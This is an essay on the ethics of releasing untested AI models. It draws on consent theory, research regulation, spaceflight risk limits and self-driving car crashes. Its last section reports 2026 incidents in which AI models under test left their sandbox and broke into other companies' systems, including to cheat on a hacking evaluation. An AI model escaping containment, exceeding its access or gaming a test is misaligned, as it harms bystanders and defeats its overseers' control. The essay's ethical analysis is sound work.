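Respecting people's autonomy is difficult when they don't know they are in a study. Even if they know, they may be unable to avoid a system that their employer or a government office is testing. They may also have no way to withdraw their data afterwards.

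Justice concerns who bears the risks and who benefits. Researchers may choose to test in places with weak oversight, or on people who know little about the dangers. They can't give vulnerable people extra protection if they don't know who is taking part. The company may keep the results to itself, and a public body that helped with the test may come to depend on the company's product.

Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that software companies have moved from separate releases to a "continual beta", in which they observe people using a product that is never finished. She describes tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and families who get free housing in return for living in a permanent marketing experiment. She sees generative AI as an extreme case because no formal process exists for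 considering its possible harms. She also argues that regulators make individuals responsible for AI safety when those individuals are the subjects of the experiment.

A notice that tells the man to check the model's answers does this too, because he can't easily check the list himself and is using the model for that reason. But he is much freer than a refugee who needs the camp's payment system, and he can go back to the older model. Taylor's argument applies better when companies build AI into basic services that people can't avoid.

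Mollen suggests two remedies and thinks they are compatible. Governments could make ethical review compulsory, as the EU has partly done for tests of high-risk systems, and institutions could train researchers and offer them voluntary advice. Compulsory review gives companies a concrete reason to comply, though they may treat it as a formality. Training and advice might change how researchers think, but they offer no protection when a company ignores them.

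### Why American research rules rarely apply

The Common Rule already requires ethical review and informed consent for much research in the United States. It covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?* It usually doesn't cover a company that develops a chatbot with its own money. The extra protections for children are narrower, covering research that the federal health department conducts or supports, according to eCFR's *To what does this subpart apply?*

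*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) quotes the rule's definition of research, which is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A developer that studies complaints only to fix its own product can say that it isn't trying to produce general knowledge. Most commercial releases therefore fall outside the rule both because of who pays for them and because of what the company wants to learn.

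In 2014, Facebook and Cornell University researchers published a study in which the company changed the mix of positive and negative posts in people's news feeds to see whether the people's own posts would change. Their posts changed slightly. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent because the policy mentioned using information for "research". The Conversation's *Facebook puts ethics of research by private companies in spotlight* argues that this was no consent at all.

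Cornell's ethics board didn't review the experiment. Facebook had run it for internal purposes, and the board decided that the university's researchers were not directly engaged in research on people because they had no contact with the users. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, objected that federal guidance requires at least one institution to count as engaged, so that somebody reviews the study. It found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this one. The journal's editors later published a statement of concern, which Retraction Watch reprinted, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

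Other laws may still apply. In *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (The Laboratorium, 2014), the law professor James Grimmelmann argued that psychological experiments on consumers without consent or oversight can be a deceptive and unfair trade practice. He also reported that Cornell had narrowed its commitment to apply the Common Rule.

AI researchers often fail to report independent ethical review or consent, even in academic papers. McKee used a language model to examine 9,556 papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023, and found 838 that collected new data from people. About 26% of the 838 reported ethical review, and 17.5% reported consent. Some of the others may have had both without mentioning it.

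### Product improvement and the burden of review

If the concern is what happens to users, the level of risk matters more than whether anyone writes a paper. Companies change their products constantly, and defenders of ordinary practice say that a developer improving its chatbot is like a shop rearranging its shelves, which most people don't think requires an ethics board. But the Facebook case suggests that a company's purpose is a poor basis for deciding what needs review, because users would have had the same experience whether Facebook published the results in a journal or used them to adjust its feed.

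The critics' better argument is about incentives. If a company needs approval to compare two versions of a model but not to release one of them to everybody, it can avoid the delay by skipping the comparison. It would then expose more people and learn less. The fourth position avoids this problem only if its supporters require review of risky releases whether or not the developer plans to study them.

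That could mean a great deal of reviewing. McKee notes that many people already find American ethics boards too bureaucratic and more concerned with procedure than with substantive ethical questions. But eCFR's *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* exempts some research and allows faster review of minor changes to approved research and of certain studies with no more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine examination. Under similar rules, a developer could change the colour of a button without asking anyone and get a quick decision on a small correction, but would need a full review for a new model that many people would use to manage their medicines.

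Companies have set up their own alternatives. Microsoft Research started an ethics review programme in 2013, and Google DeepMind, where McKee works, created a review committee in 2019. Such committees may understand the technology better than a university board would, and they can probably decide faster. But McKee says that reviewers should have no financial interest in the outcome, a standard that is hard for employees to meet when their company wants to launch the product.

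## Can anyone consent to a risk that has not been measured?

An ethics board would want to see what the developer plans to tell users. If nobody has tested the model on prescription lists, the developer can only say that it doesn't know how often the model misses a dangerous drug combination. A user can still click "accept", but it is unclear what they would be accepting.

People often confuse the question of whether consent can be informed when nobody knows the odds with the question of whether some risks are too high for consent to justify, even when everybody knows the odds. An untested model raises the first question, even though it may turn out to be harmless. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers raises the second, because the risk is high and anyone can work out the odds.

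### Two honest notices

Suppose the developer has tested its model thoroughly and found that about one list in 10,000 gets an answer that could cause serious harm. It could tell users:

- "In our tests, about one list in 10,000 got an answer that could have put someone in hospital. Ask a pharmacist before you change a dose."

If it has tested nothing, it could tell them:

- "We have not tested this model on lists of medicines. Dangerous answers could turn up in one list in 100 or one in a million. We expect results in March and will send them to you."

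The second notice follows good practice in medicine. *Ethics of HIV cure research* suggests giving scientific uncertainty its own section in a consent form. *Medication of Hydroxychloroquine, Remdesivir and Convalescent Plasma during the COVID-19 Pandemic* recommends sending patients new findings as they emerge, so that patients can reconsider their consent.

It still leaves the man much worse off. If he thinks one in 100 and one in a million are equally likely, his average risk is about one in 200, almost all of it from the one-in-100 possibility. After a test, he would close the window if the risk were one in 100 and carry on if it were one in a million. Until then, he has to make the same choice in both cases.

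Few developers could honestly post the first notice either. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, pharmacists would have to check about 30,000 lists and find no dangerous answers. But checking even 300 lists and finding none would make the worst possibility in the second notice unlikely.

### Whether admitting ignorance is enough

Philosophers debated this question in 2020, when some researchers wanted to test Covid vaccines by deliberately infecting young, healthy volunteers. Nobody yet understood why the disease killed some young people and spared others. *Back to WHAT?* argued that it would be hard to justify enrolling even Covid researchers, because the most knowledgeable people were still "deeply ignorant".

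Steel, Buchak and Eyal (2020) argued in *Why continuing uncertainties are no reason to postpone challenge trials* that informed consent requires researchers only to share their best current understanding, including how uncertain it is. If consent required near-complete knowledge, hardly anyone could consent to research, which exists to fill gaps in knowledge.

Steel and colleagues' best guess was that infection would kill 0.03% of people in their twenties. For illustration, they supposed that the true rate might be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.3%. A cautious volunteer could decide as if it were 0.3%, and another could go by the best guess. They thought competent adults should be free to take any reasonable approach. They called relying on the best guess neutral, since the true rate was as likely to be lower as higher.

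A middle estimate can understate the average risk. If 0.003%, 0.03% and 0.3% are equally likely, the average is 0.11%, nearly four times the middle figure, because a tenfold error upwards adds far more risk than a tenfold error downwards removes. Later data put the rate at only 0.007%, but a volunteer who wanted to be neutral should still have asked whether the best guess already allowed for this asymmetry.

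Keren and Lev (2020), in *Uncertainty, error and informed consent to challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines*, agreed that people can consent without knowing the odds, but they distinguished ignorance from error. Someone who knows that she lacks information can be more careful or decline to take part, whereas someone with a false belief can't allow for its being false. If volunteers join only because researchers have misdescribed the risk, their consent is invalid, even if the mistake was honest. Such mistakes are more likely when there is little evidence, so whoever approves a trial should ask how likely the volunteers' consent is to be valid.

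A vague warning can cause this kind of error. The man may read that a model is "experimental and can make mistakes" and assume that somebody has counted the mistakes and found them rare. He would be wrong, and would not know to be careful. The second notice above is better mainly because it prevents that assumption.

The Covid case was also easier to defend than most AI releases. The researchers had an estimate, and they expected delay to lead to more deaths. Steel and colleagues accepted that waiting would make sense if a large safety improvement were imminent, such as a treatment that regulators were about to approve. Having pharmacists check stored lists for a week looks like an improvement of that sort.

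### Ignorance that a cheap test would cure

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, the philosopher Dougherty explains why the developer's conduct affects how much the man's agreement can justify. He starts with a case in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is hurt while taking a short cut across the site. Whether the pedestrian is responsible for the injury depends partly on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took precautions and publicised the danger. Anyone who relies on another person's choice as a justification has duties to help that person choose well, and can't use the choice as a justification if the person made it because those duties were breached.

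Dougherty holds that people must disclose only what they can reasonably be expected to be aware of. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 and explained every risk known at the time did nothing wrong, because nobody had discovered the danger. But a researcher who gave the same treatment in 2000 without mentioning the radiation would have breached the duty to disclose.

He doesn't discuss whether they must also find out what they don't know. The developer of the man's model falls between the two researchers, because it doesn't know the error rate but could learn it within days. It seems closer to the researcher of 2000, since otherwise a company could reduce its duty to disclose by deliberately not looking for risks, as Merck did with the heart risks of Vioxx. A general model has countless uses, so it is reasonable to expect a developer to test only those that are common and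 could do serious harm.

If someone would have used the model whatever the tests showed, the failure to test didn't cause his choice. On Dougherty's account, he could then complain of negligence, but his consent would still be valid. Until somebody runs the tests, nobody can say whether his complaint is negligence or invalid consent.

Dougherty also describes a case in which nobody is at fault and consent still fails. A medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving her carries a 50% risk of paralysis, waiting for engineers carries a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse and kill her, and propping up the shelter would crush her foot. They share no language, so the medic can only mime moving her, and she gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty thinks she hasn't validly consented, because she doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to do whatever is best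 for her instead.

Dougherty thinks people can take on risks whose details they don't follow, provided they know roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. A developer that has tested nothing can describe how bad a wrong answer about blood thinners might be, but not how likely one is. It also knows that none of its users know the likelihood either. This gap matters much less for a dinner recipe, where the worst likely outcome is a ruined meal. For medicines, Dougherty's argument suggests that admitting ignorance isn't enough when a cheap test was available.

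Some risks are hard to measure before people consent to them. In a June 2026 seminar at Ethox, a bioethics centre in Oxford, Tsutomu Sawai discussed people who donate cells for research on embryo models. Neither the donors nor the scientists can foresee what later researchers will do with the cells, or which uses will prove morally troubling. Sawai argued that consent still shows willingness and helps to prevent coercion, but can't authorise such open-ended uses, so institutions must protect donors through oversight and publicly defensible rules. Similarly, no developer can measure the effects of talking to an AI companion every night for five years until the first users have done so.

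### What consent leaves out

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher O'Neill (2001) doubts that better notices can solve the problem. People consent to an action as described to them, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to its consequences, even likely ones. A patient may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to learn that she will develop a disease, if nobody has explained what a positive result means. Similarly, the man might agree to use a model that misses one dangerous combination in 10,000 without thinking he had agreed to risk a fall on the stairs.

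O'Neill thinks more fine print would make things worse, because people already get more than they have time to read. She also warns against treating silence as consent, since people often fail to object because they haven't noticed what is happening. Users of an app on Google's "latest" setting haven't refused an experimental model, but nobody has asked them whether they accept one.

Developers may also owe the public information that has little to do with any one user's consent. In another of Dougherty's examples, a politician breaks the law by hiding a donation, and a neighbour who would have objected to the donor invites the politician to dinner. The politician has wronged the public but isn't trespassing in the neighbour's house. A developer that stopped publishing its quarterly error counts could fail researchers and regulators in the same way, without undoing the consent of users who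 already had those figures.

### Risks too high for consent to justify

Most research regulations set no ceiling on the risks that informed adults may accept. But Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code, quoted in *Self-censorship*, rules out experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," when the physicians running the experiment are also its subjects. Review committees generally reject some studies as too dangerous, and *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, 2024) tries to explain what justifies this.

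Segal and Wendler, who work on bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health, imagine a study that gives each of ten volunteers a 50% chance of dying and has a one in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the deaths, but they think the study would still be wrong. Damage to public trust in research, a common explanation, is not an adequate reason, because it implies the study would be acceptable if the researchers kept it secret or ran it while a war distracted everyone. They therefore look for the limit on acceptable risk in consent itself.

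Consent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong, such as entering someone's home. But it can't make it permissible to enslave someone, or to play Russian roulette with a gun pointed at their head.

Segal and Wendler offer two explanations for this. The first is their Interest Principle, which says that consent can't make an action permissible if people are better off without the power to permit actions of that kind. Hardly anyone would gain from being able to consent to Russian roulette, and someone who consented by mistake could die. The principle applies to the power in general, not to each use of it. If every act of consent had to be in the person's own interest, nobody could consent to even a small risk for a stranger's sake, or to a bad bargain.

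The other explanation is that people have this power because they are autonomous, and treating them as if they lacked it would be disrespectful. But respecting someone also means taking her other interests seriously, including her interest in staying alive. Torturing a person is disrespectful even if she has agreed to it. A rock climber may find a meaning in danger that she couldn't find in anything safer, so stopping her might be disrespectful. Volunteers for medical research, in contrast, can usually help people in safer ways.

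The two explanations lead to roughly the same limit, though Segal and Wendler don't put a number on it. They work from examples, such as taking a kidney biopsy purely for research. Donating a kidney kills about 0.03–0.06% of donors, and estimates of the death rate from a biopsy range from 0.0125% to 0.3%. Segal and Wendler conclude that since people may donate kidneys, they may also agree to research biopsies. But the highest estimate for a biopsy is five times the highest for donation. The comparison is convincing only if the limit is fairly loose or the true death rate from a biopsy is nearer the low end, which is possible because the estimates come from patients with kidney disease.

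The Interest Principle could also apply to unmeasured risks, although Segal and Wendler don't discuss these. The question would be whether people are better off with the power to accept a risk of unknown size. They are more likely to make mistakes without figures, but without that power nobody could join the first human trial of a drug. People seem better off with the power when the possible harm is small or there is no safer way to measure the risk, and better off without it when the harm could be grave and someone could easily have measured the risk.

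### Whether there should be a limit at all

Eyal (2020), in *Is There an Ethical Upper Limit on Risks to Study Participants?*, argues that there is no upper limit if the study is valuable enough. *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), a philosophy blog post, likewise argues that if participants give informed consent, the value of the knowledge only has to outweigh the risk. Difficult cases arise when the general good conflicts with respect for people's choices, and a valuable study with willing volunteers involves no such conflict.

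Segal and Wendler also list Robert Steel among those who deny fixed limits. They cite Shaw for a libertarian version of this view, which holds that a limit infringes people's right to decide what to do with their own bodies. In *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, Eyal points out that research ethics forbids willing adults to take part in very risky studies, which is awkward for the many followers of Kant who object to forcing choices on adults for their own good.

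Segal and Wendler's example is a little unfair to these critics, because a one in 10,000 chance of a slight improvement sounds like a waste of lives. Suppose instead that ten volunteers faced the same 50% risk in a study that was certain to end a disease that kills millions. Many people would hesitate to forbid it. Segal and Wendler could reply that such certainty almost never exists, and that a power ordinary people would often misuse shouldn't depend on such a rare case. That reply is a reasonable defence of a rule for review committees, but it is less convincing as an account of what the ten volunteers could permit.

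Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe propose a middle position. They don't set a limit in advance, but they urge caution because nobody can be sure how much society will gain from a particular study. They compare research with other risks people take for others' benefit, such as donating an organ or fighting fires. A committee can then compare a study's risks with these, and Steel and colleagues adopted the risk of kidney donation and a 1% risk of death as possible ceilings for their Covid trials. Segal and Wendler object that the comparison doesn't explain why the risks of firefighting are acceptable. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* reports no consensus on whether research with healthy volunteers needs a ceiling.

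### When users take the risk for themselves

This debate is about net risk, the part of a risk that possible benefits to the volunteer don't offset. A healthy person who gives researchers a piece of kidney gets no medical benefit in return. The man hopes to benefit from the model, so much of his risk may not count as net risk.

Suppose 10,000 people check their medicines with the model. It spots 50 dangerous combinations that they would otherwise have missed, and its wrong answers seriously harm one person. Each user is safer on average, so there is no net risk and no ceiling applies. If it instead spotted one dangerous combination and seriously harmed 50 people, the net risk would be 49 in 10,000. That is about eight times the highest estimate of the risk of dying from a kidney donation, although the harms would mostly be less severe than death. Without tests, neither the man nor the developer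 knows which case they are in.

The answer also depends on what else a person could do. If a pharmacist down the road would have caught all 50 combinations, the model adds danger and saves only a walk. For someone with no pharmacist nearby, the same model could still be worth using. (The tablets are his mother's, which is a further problem.)

Using a model early adds a risk of its own. If the developer will have tested and corrected the model within six months, a user who starts now accepts extra risk in return for six months of convenience, and the developer gets data. When the convenience is small, the user takes most of that extra risk for other people, much as a research volunteer does. Segal and Wendler allow people to take large risks for others because many find such sacrifices deeply important. It is easy to believe that a kidney donor feels this way, but few people would say the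 same about helping a company improve its product.

### What people take from a warning

All this assumes that users take in what the developer tells them. Dougherty notes that research regularly finds that patients and volunteers don't understand basic facts doctors have explained to them, and that everyone agrees to terms without reading them. He thinks people are responsible for this kind of ignorance if the terms are a reasonable length. That excuses a developer whose user skips a two-line warning, but probably not one that hides the warning in a 200-page card.

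People can also read a warning and still expect too much. *Informed Consent in Right-To-Try Cases* (2016) describes an interview study by Sulmasy and colleagues with patients entering cancer trials. More than a third attributed their optimism about the trial to other people's expectations. They wanted to please their families or be "model patients". A fuller consent form would do little to change this optimism, because the form didn't cause it.

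*Direct-to-Consumer AI Health Services* (Chia, Beck and colleagues, 2026) examined DermAssist, an app Google offered to the public from 2021 to 2024 that used three photographs to suggest what a skin condition might be. Its website prominently warned that the app did not provide a diagnosis, but a reader could easily have taken the warning as a formality. The same website advertised that the app could identify more than 90% of the skin conditions people most often search for, and Google's announcement compared its accuracy to that of dermatologists. The site also mentioned a European safety mark, which for this class of device means only that the company has certified itself.

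Chia and colleagues also cite a pilot study of an AI skin app that patients could use before seeing their doctor. Among those who had a harmless spot and got a low-risk rating, 54% said they would have been reassured and cancelled the appointment. Cancelling would have done these patients no harm, and people don't always do what they say they would. But a patient whose cancer the app had missed would get the same low-risk rating.

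Even an accurate figure can mislead. Google's researchers reported how often the app's first suggestion was right for each of six skin types:

| Skin type | Patients in the test | First suggestion correct | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker white | 2,412 | 82% | 81–84% |
| Brown | 101 | 84% | 77–91% |
| Dark brown or black | 1 | 100% | None |

The app scored 100% for patients with the darkest skin because the test included only one such patient and the app got that case right. An app that was right half the time would have had an even chance of the same score.

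Chia and colleagues give another example, a model outside medicine with an accuracy of 94.6%. It found only one of the 898 positive cases. If the positives had been people with a disease, 897 of them would have gone undiagnosed. A program that called every case negative would also have scored 94.6%.

### Precision consent

Their remedy, "precision consent", has the AI do some of what a good doctor does when explaining a risk. They model it on court decisions that require doctors to consider the particular patient. In the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker*, the court held that a surgeon should have disclosed a one in 14,000 risk of blindness because the patient had made clear that she was especially afraid of it.

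The proposal has three parts. First, the system declines to answer when it is too uncertain and refers the user to a professional. This protects people who don't read warnings. Second, it shows an accuracy figure based on people like the user, for example of the same age, sex and skin type. Third, users decide how much worse it would be to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm, and the system adjusts its answers to match.

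The third part uses simple mathematics. Suppose the system estimates a probability *p* that a mole is cancerous. If M is how bad a missed cancer would be and A is how bad a false alarm would be, calling the mole harmless carries an average harm of *p* × M, and calling it suspicious carries an average harm of (1 − *p*) × A. The system should raise the alarm when the first harm is larger, which happens when *p* is above A ÷ (A + M). If both mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% for someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and to 1% for someone who considers it 99 times as bad. Users can set the threshold without knowing any statistics, because it depends on how bad they consider each mistake.

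The personalised accuracy figure is harder to get right. Chia and colleagues expect it to be lower for people who are rare in the data, but by Google's figures a user with very dark skin would have seen 100%. Narrower groups also make the figure less reliable. If the 101 patients with brown skin were spread evenly over two sexes and three age bands, each group would have about 17 people, and its accuracy figure could be off by about 17 percentage points either way. It would be safer to show the low end of the range, or to decline to answer.

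Chia and colleagues describe the scheme as theoretical. It suits systems that choose between a few diagnoses and can report how sure they are. A chatbot that writes a paragraph about eight medicines has no single threshold to adjust, and it can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. The scheme also depends on testing, because an untested system has no reliable accuracy figure to personalise. If such a system followed the first rule strictly, it would decline to answer anyone.

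### Children and people in distress

Medical research guidelines are much stricter when participants can't consent for themselves. If a study offers a child no medical benefit, the guidelines generally allow only minimal risk or slightly more. In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) argues that the limit should be the level of risk children meet in ordinary life, since accepting those risks is part of a reasonable balance between safety and a life worth living.

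That standard needs care with AI, because once millions of teenagers talk to chatbots every day, a developer could argue that chatbots are an ordinary risk, even though nobody had tested them when the habit began. The comparison should be with risks that people have had time to examine, such as those of riding a bicycle.

Developers should also handle uncertainty differently when the users are children. Steel and colleagues let adults choose how pessimistic to be, but think it plausible that someone deciding for a child should assume the risk is near the top of its possible range. On that view, if the rate of dangerous answers could be anywhere from one in a million conversations to one in 100, the developer should plan for one in 100. Few uses would benefit a child enough to justify that risk, so the developer would have to exclude children or run enough tests to bring the upper estimate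 down.

Adults can be poorly placed to consent too. O'Neill observes that patients often have to decide in "weakness and distress", among people who know more than they do. *Informed Consent in Right-To-Try Cases* compares dying patients with the man in *Kaimowitz*, a 1973 Michigan case. He was confined to a state psychiatric hospital and had agreed to experimental brain surgery to control his aggression. The court held that nobody in his position could give truly voluntary consent to the surgery. Dying patients are free to leave the hospital, but the paper argues that their situation also puts pressure on them, and recommends that someone else review their consent.

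A second reviewer is impractical for someone who opens a chatbot at three in the morning. Dougherty's distinction is easier to apply. A refusal can count even when an agreement wouldn't. Hospital staff may not force medicine on a drunk patient who refuses it, even though he is too drunk to validly consent to it. Similarly, a companion app should stop when a distressed user asks it to, but it shouldn't treat her wish to continue as permission to try an untested style of therapy on her. Accepting the terms months earlier, when she was calm, doesn't give that permission either, since she agreed to chat with an experimental product and probably never pictured relying on it in a crisis.

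## Does the risk stay with the people who accepted it?

The man accepted the terms, but his mother will take the tablets. If she asked him to check her medication list and knows that the model is experimental, she has more or less agreed through him. If he never told her, she hasn't agreed to anything, even though the developer can show that he accepted the terms.

All four positions would support her, because one person's consent doesn't waive another person's claims. Even Flanigan, who gives willing adults the most freedom, accepts limits on antibiotics, since careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Under expanded access, a dying patient can be denied a drug if supplying it would spoil a trial that later patients need. People who want approval or ethical review before a release already limit the risks users may accept for themselves, so they have even less reason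 to let users accept risks for strangers.

The four positions therefore disagree mainly about risk that stays with the user. Bystander risk, which falls on people who neither use a system nor agreed to its use, needs some other justification. The share of AI's danger that falls on bystanders depends on what people use it for.

### What a space tourist signs

American law on commercial spaceflight separates risk to passengers from risk to the public unusually clearly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, but since 2004 Congress has largely barred it from regulating passenger safety. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, that bar now expires on 1 January 2028.

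Passengers get information instead of safety rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires the company to tell them in writing, before it takes their money, that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The company must list every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them and say that there are also unknown hazards. It must also give the number of people who have flown in space, the number who died or were seriously hurt, and the record of its own vehicle. Someone with no special training must be able to understand all this. Passengers can then ask questions before they sign a form that names the vehicle.

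The man got one line saying the model can make mistakes. Under rules like these, the developer would have to tell him how well the model had performed on prescription lists and ask for his consent again whenever it switched him to a new model. An app on Google's "latest" setting, which changes models without anyone's consent, couldn't comply.

A space company must also test its vehicle in flight before carrying passengers, so even a scheme that relies heavily on consent requires some evidence first.

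Passengers also waive their claims against the government, except for wilful misconduct, but they can't waive the claims of someone on the ground whose property the rocket damages.

The ban on passenger-safety rules, which Congress calls a "learning period", was meant to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) notes that no tourist has died on a commercial flight, although a test flight in 2014 killed one pilot and injured another. The FAA can already restrict a design or practice that has caused a serious injury or nearly caused one. In 2023 the RAND Corporation advised that the period should end, but in 2025 an industry committee saw no urgent need for new rules because the business was still at an early stage. Critics reply that companies have been slow to write voluntary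 safety standards and would work faster if regulation were approaching.

After more than twenty years, "early stage" is a weak excuse, though there have been few flights to learn from. Ending the period after a set amount of experience would make more sense than ending it on a set date. The FAA has listed signs that would show the industry is ready, but admits they have no measurable thresholds. An AI developer leaves the same gap if it calls a model "experimental" without saying what would end the experiment.

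### Limits on risk to the public

People under the flight path don't sign anything, so the FAA limits the danger to them in advance. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* sets these limits for each launch:

| Who is at risk | Highest risk allowed per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million |
| Workers at neighbouring operations, as a group | 2 expected casualties per 10,000 launches |
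| Any one of those workers | 1 in 100,000 |

A casualty is a death or serious injury. To get the expected number of casualties, the company multiplies the chance of each accident by the number of casualties it would cause and adds up the results. A one in 10,000 chance of one casualty counts the same as a one in a million chance of a hundred.

A separate rule covers rare disasters. The company can meet it by being able to abort the flight, or by showing that if the failure did happen, the expected number of casualties would be no more than 0.001. The company can't pass that second test if the failure would hurt a hundred people, however unlikely the failure is.

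The remaining option is to prove that the vehicle is reliable, which is very hard with something new. According to the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, which advised the FAA on its launch rules, the agency's guidance sets the standard at 87,000 flights without a failure. The FAA had licensed only about 900 launches and 54 re-entries. The committee complains that spacecraft returning to Earth can't realistically satisfy any of the three options, and it wants a more flexible rule. It may be right about re-entry, but the general approach is sensible, because a company that can't show its product rarely fails should at least be able to limit the harm from a failure.

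These limits apply to each launch and don't cap the total risk from all launches. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the FAA expects to license 10,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If each one reached the collective limit, the public would suffer about one casualty a year. The FAA has suggested a yearly risk budget for the whole industry, but the committee couldn't agree on it.

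The total matters even more for AI. Suppose a chatbot has a one in a million chance of seriously hurting a bystander in each conversation. With a million conversations a day, it would seriously hurt about one bystander a day.

Regulators and companies still argue about how high the limits should be. The committee asked the FAA to consider raising them because satellites have become so valuable and engineers understand launches better. The agency has also made exceptions, such as its *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) lists five changes to launch licensing, proposed in October, that would simplify analyses and paperwork but leave the limits alone. Still, when a limit is written down in advance, anyone who wants to put the public at greater risk has to argue for it openly.

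### Test cars on public roads

American regulators set no such limit for software that drives cars. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before it hit her. But it never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed its software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee responsible for taking over was looking at her phone. Uber and its employee had chosen to take part in the test, and Arizona had welcomed such tests, but nobody had asked Herzberg whether she accepted the risk.

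With driver assistance, only the car's owner agrees to the risk. In 2019 a man in Key Largo, Florida, was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver was to blame because it had warned owners to stay alert. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. Accepting the warnings may have weakened any complaint the driver had, but it did not weaken the couple's.

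As of 2025, federal law didn't require anyone to approve driving software before it went on the road. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. States set their own testing rules. California requires permits, while some other states have required much less.

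Defenders of road testing rightly reply that some evidence can come only from public roads. About one person dies for every 100 million miles Americans drive. To be 95% confident that a fleet of automated cars does no worse, its operator would need about 300 million miles without a death. Nobody can drive that far on a test track, and if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, pedestrians will benefit too. But Uber could have used dummies to find out whether its car recognised a woman with a bicycle, and companies should run tests like that before they use public roads.

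### Who an AI system can hurt

AI differs from rockets and cars in that one model can be used for very different things.

| Use | Example | Who besides the user can be hurt | How much the user can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | A woman asks about her own tablets | Usually nobody | Most of the risk |
| Messages and decisions about others | A landlord has a model rank applicants | The people the user writes to, cares for or judges | Only the user's share |
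| Agents acting on outside systems | A model places orders and changes files by itself | Anyone whose systems it can reach | Little |
| Capabilities that could enable mass harm | A model finds flaws in software that hospitals rely on | Possibly millions of people | Almost nothing |

Most chatbot conversations probably involve private advice, but the worst possible harms come from other uses. Consent therefore covers much ordinary use of AI but hardly any of its most serious danger.

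Private advice can also affect other people. If a chatbot wrongly tells the woman that her new tablets won't make her drowsy, she may fall asleep at the wheel and injure someone. People accept this sort of risk from books and from one another's advice. Treating every health question as a danger to the public would be excessive, but a developer that tests its model on questions about medicines should include some about driving.

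The man who asks about his mother's prescriptions is making a decision about somebody else, but she can at least talk to him about it. An applicant for a flat may never learn that a model ranked her, and she can't switch to an older version. The landlord is the right person to tell her, but he can only pass on what he knows. The developer therefore owes him the model's error rates for ranking applicants, including how they differ between groups, or a plain statement that nobody has measured them.

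When an AI agent acts by itself, its user may not know what it will do to complete a task. He can give it access to his own files and accept that it may delete them, but he can't give it permission to enter another company's computers. A developer can test whether an agent stays within its permissions by giving it a task it can finish only by exceeding them, and counting how often it stops.

The user may be the one who causes mass harm, so his consent is irrelevant to that risk. A very small probability can also make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose releasing a model has a one in ten million chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1, a thousand times the collective limit for a rocket launch. Nobody could measure a probability that small for a new AI model, so the developer couldn't show that it had met even a much looser limit.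 The FAA's rule on rare disasters is a better guide than its limit on expected casualties, because it takes into account how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could stop it.

The same terms of service can cover all four uses. A developer could instead offer private advice widely, restrict what agents can access, and limit the most dangerous abilities to users it has vetted.

### Tests that reached other companies

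In 2026 AI models harmed bystanders before there were any customers to give consent. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI then said the attackers were its own models. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models had left an isolated test environment and broken into a Hugging Face database to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) adds that the agents had breached a second company, and that Anthropic's Claude models got into three companies' systems during Anthropic's own tests.

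The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the Hugging Face incident to a new aeroplane falling on people who weren't passengers. A company can usually test a dangerous product on its own premises, as a carmaker can crash trucks in a closed arena. But an AI model tested on the company's premises can do harm elsewhere if the test environment has a way out.

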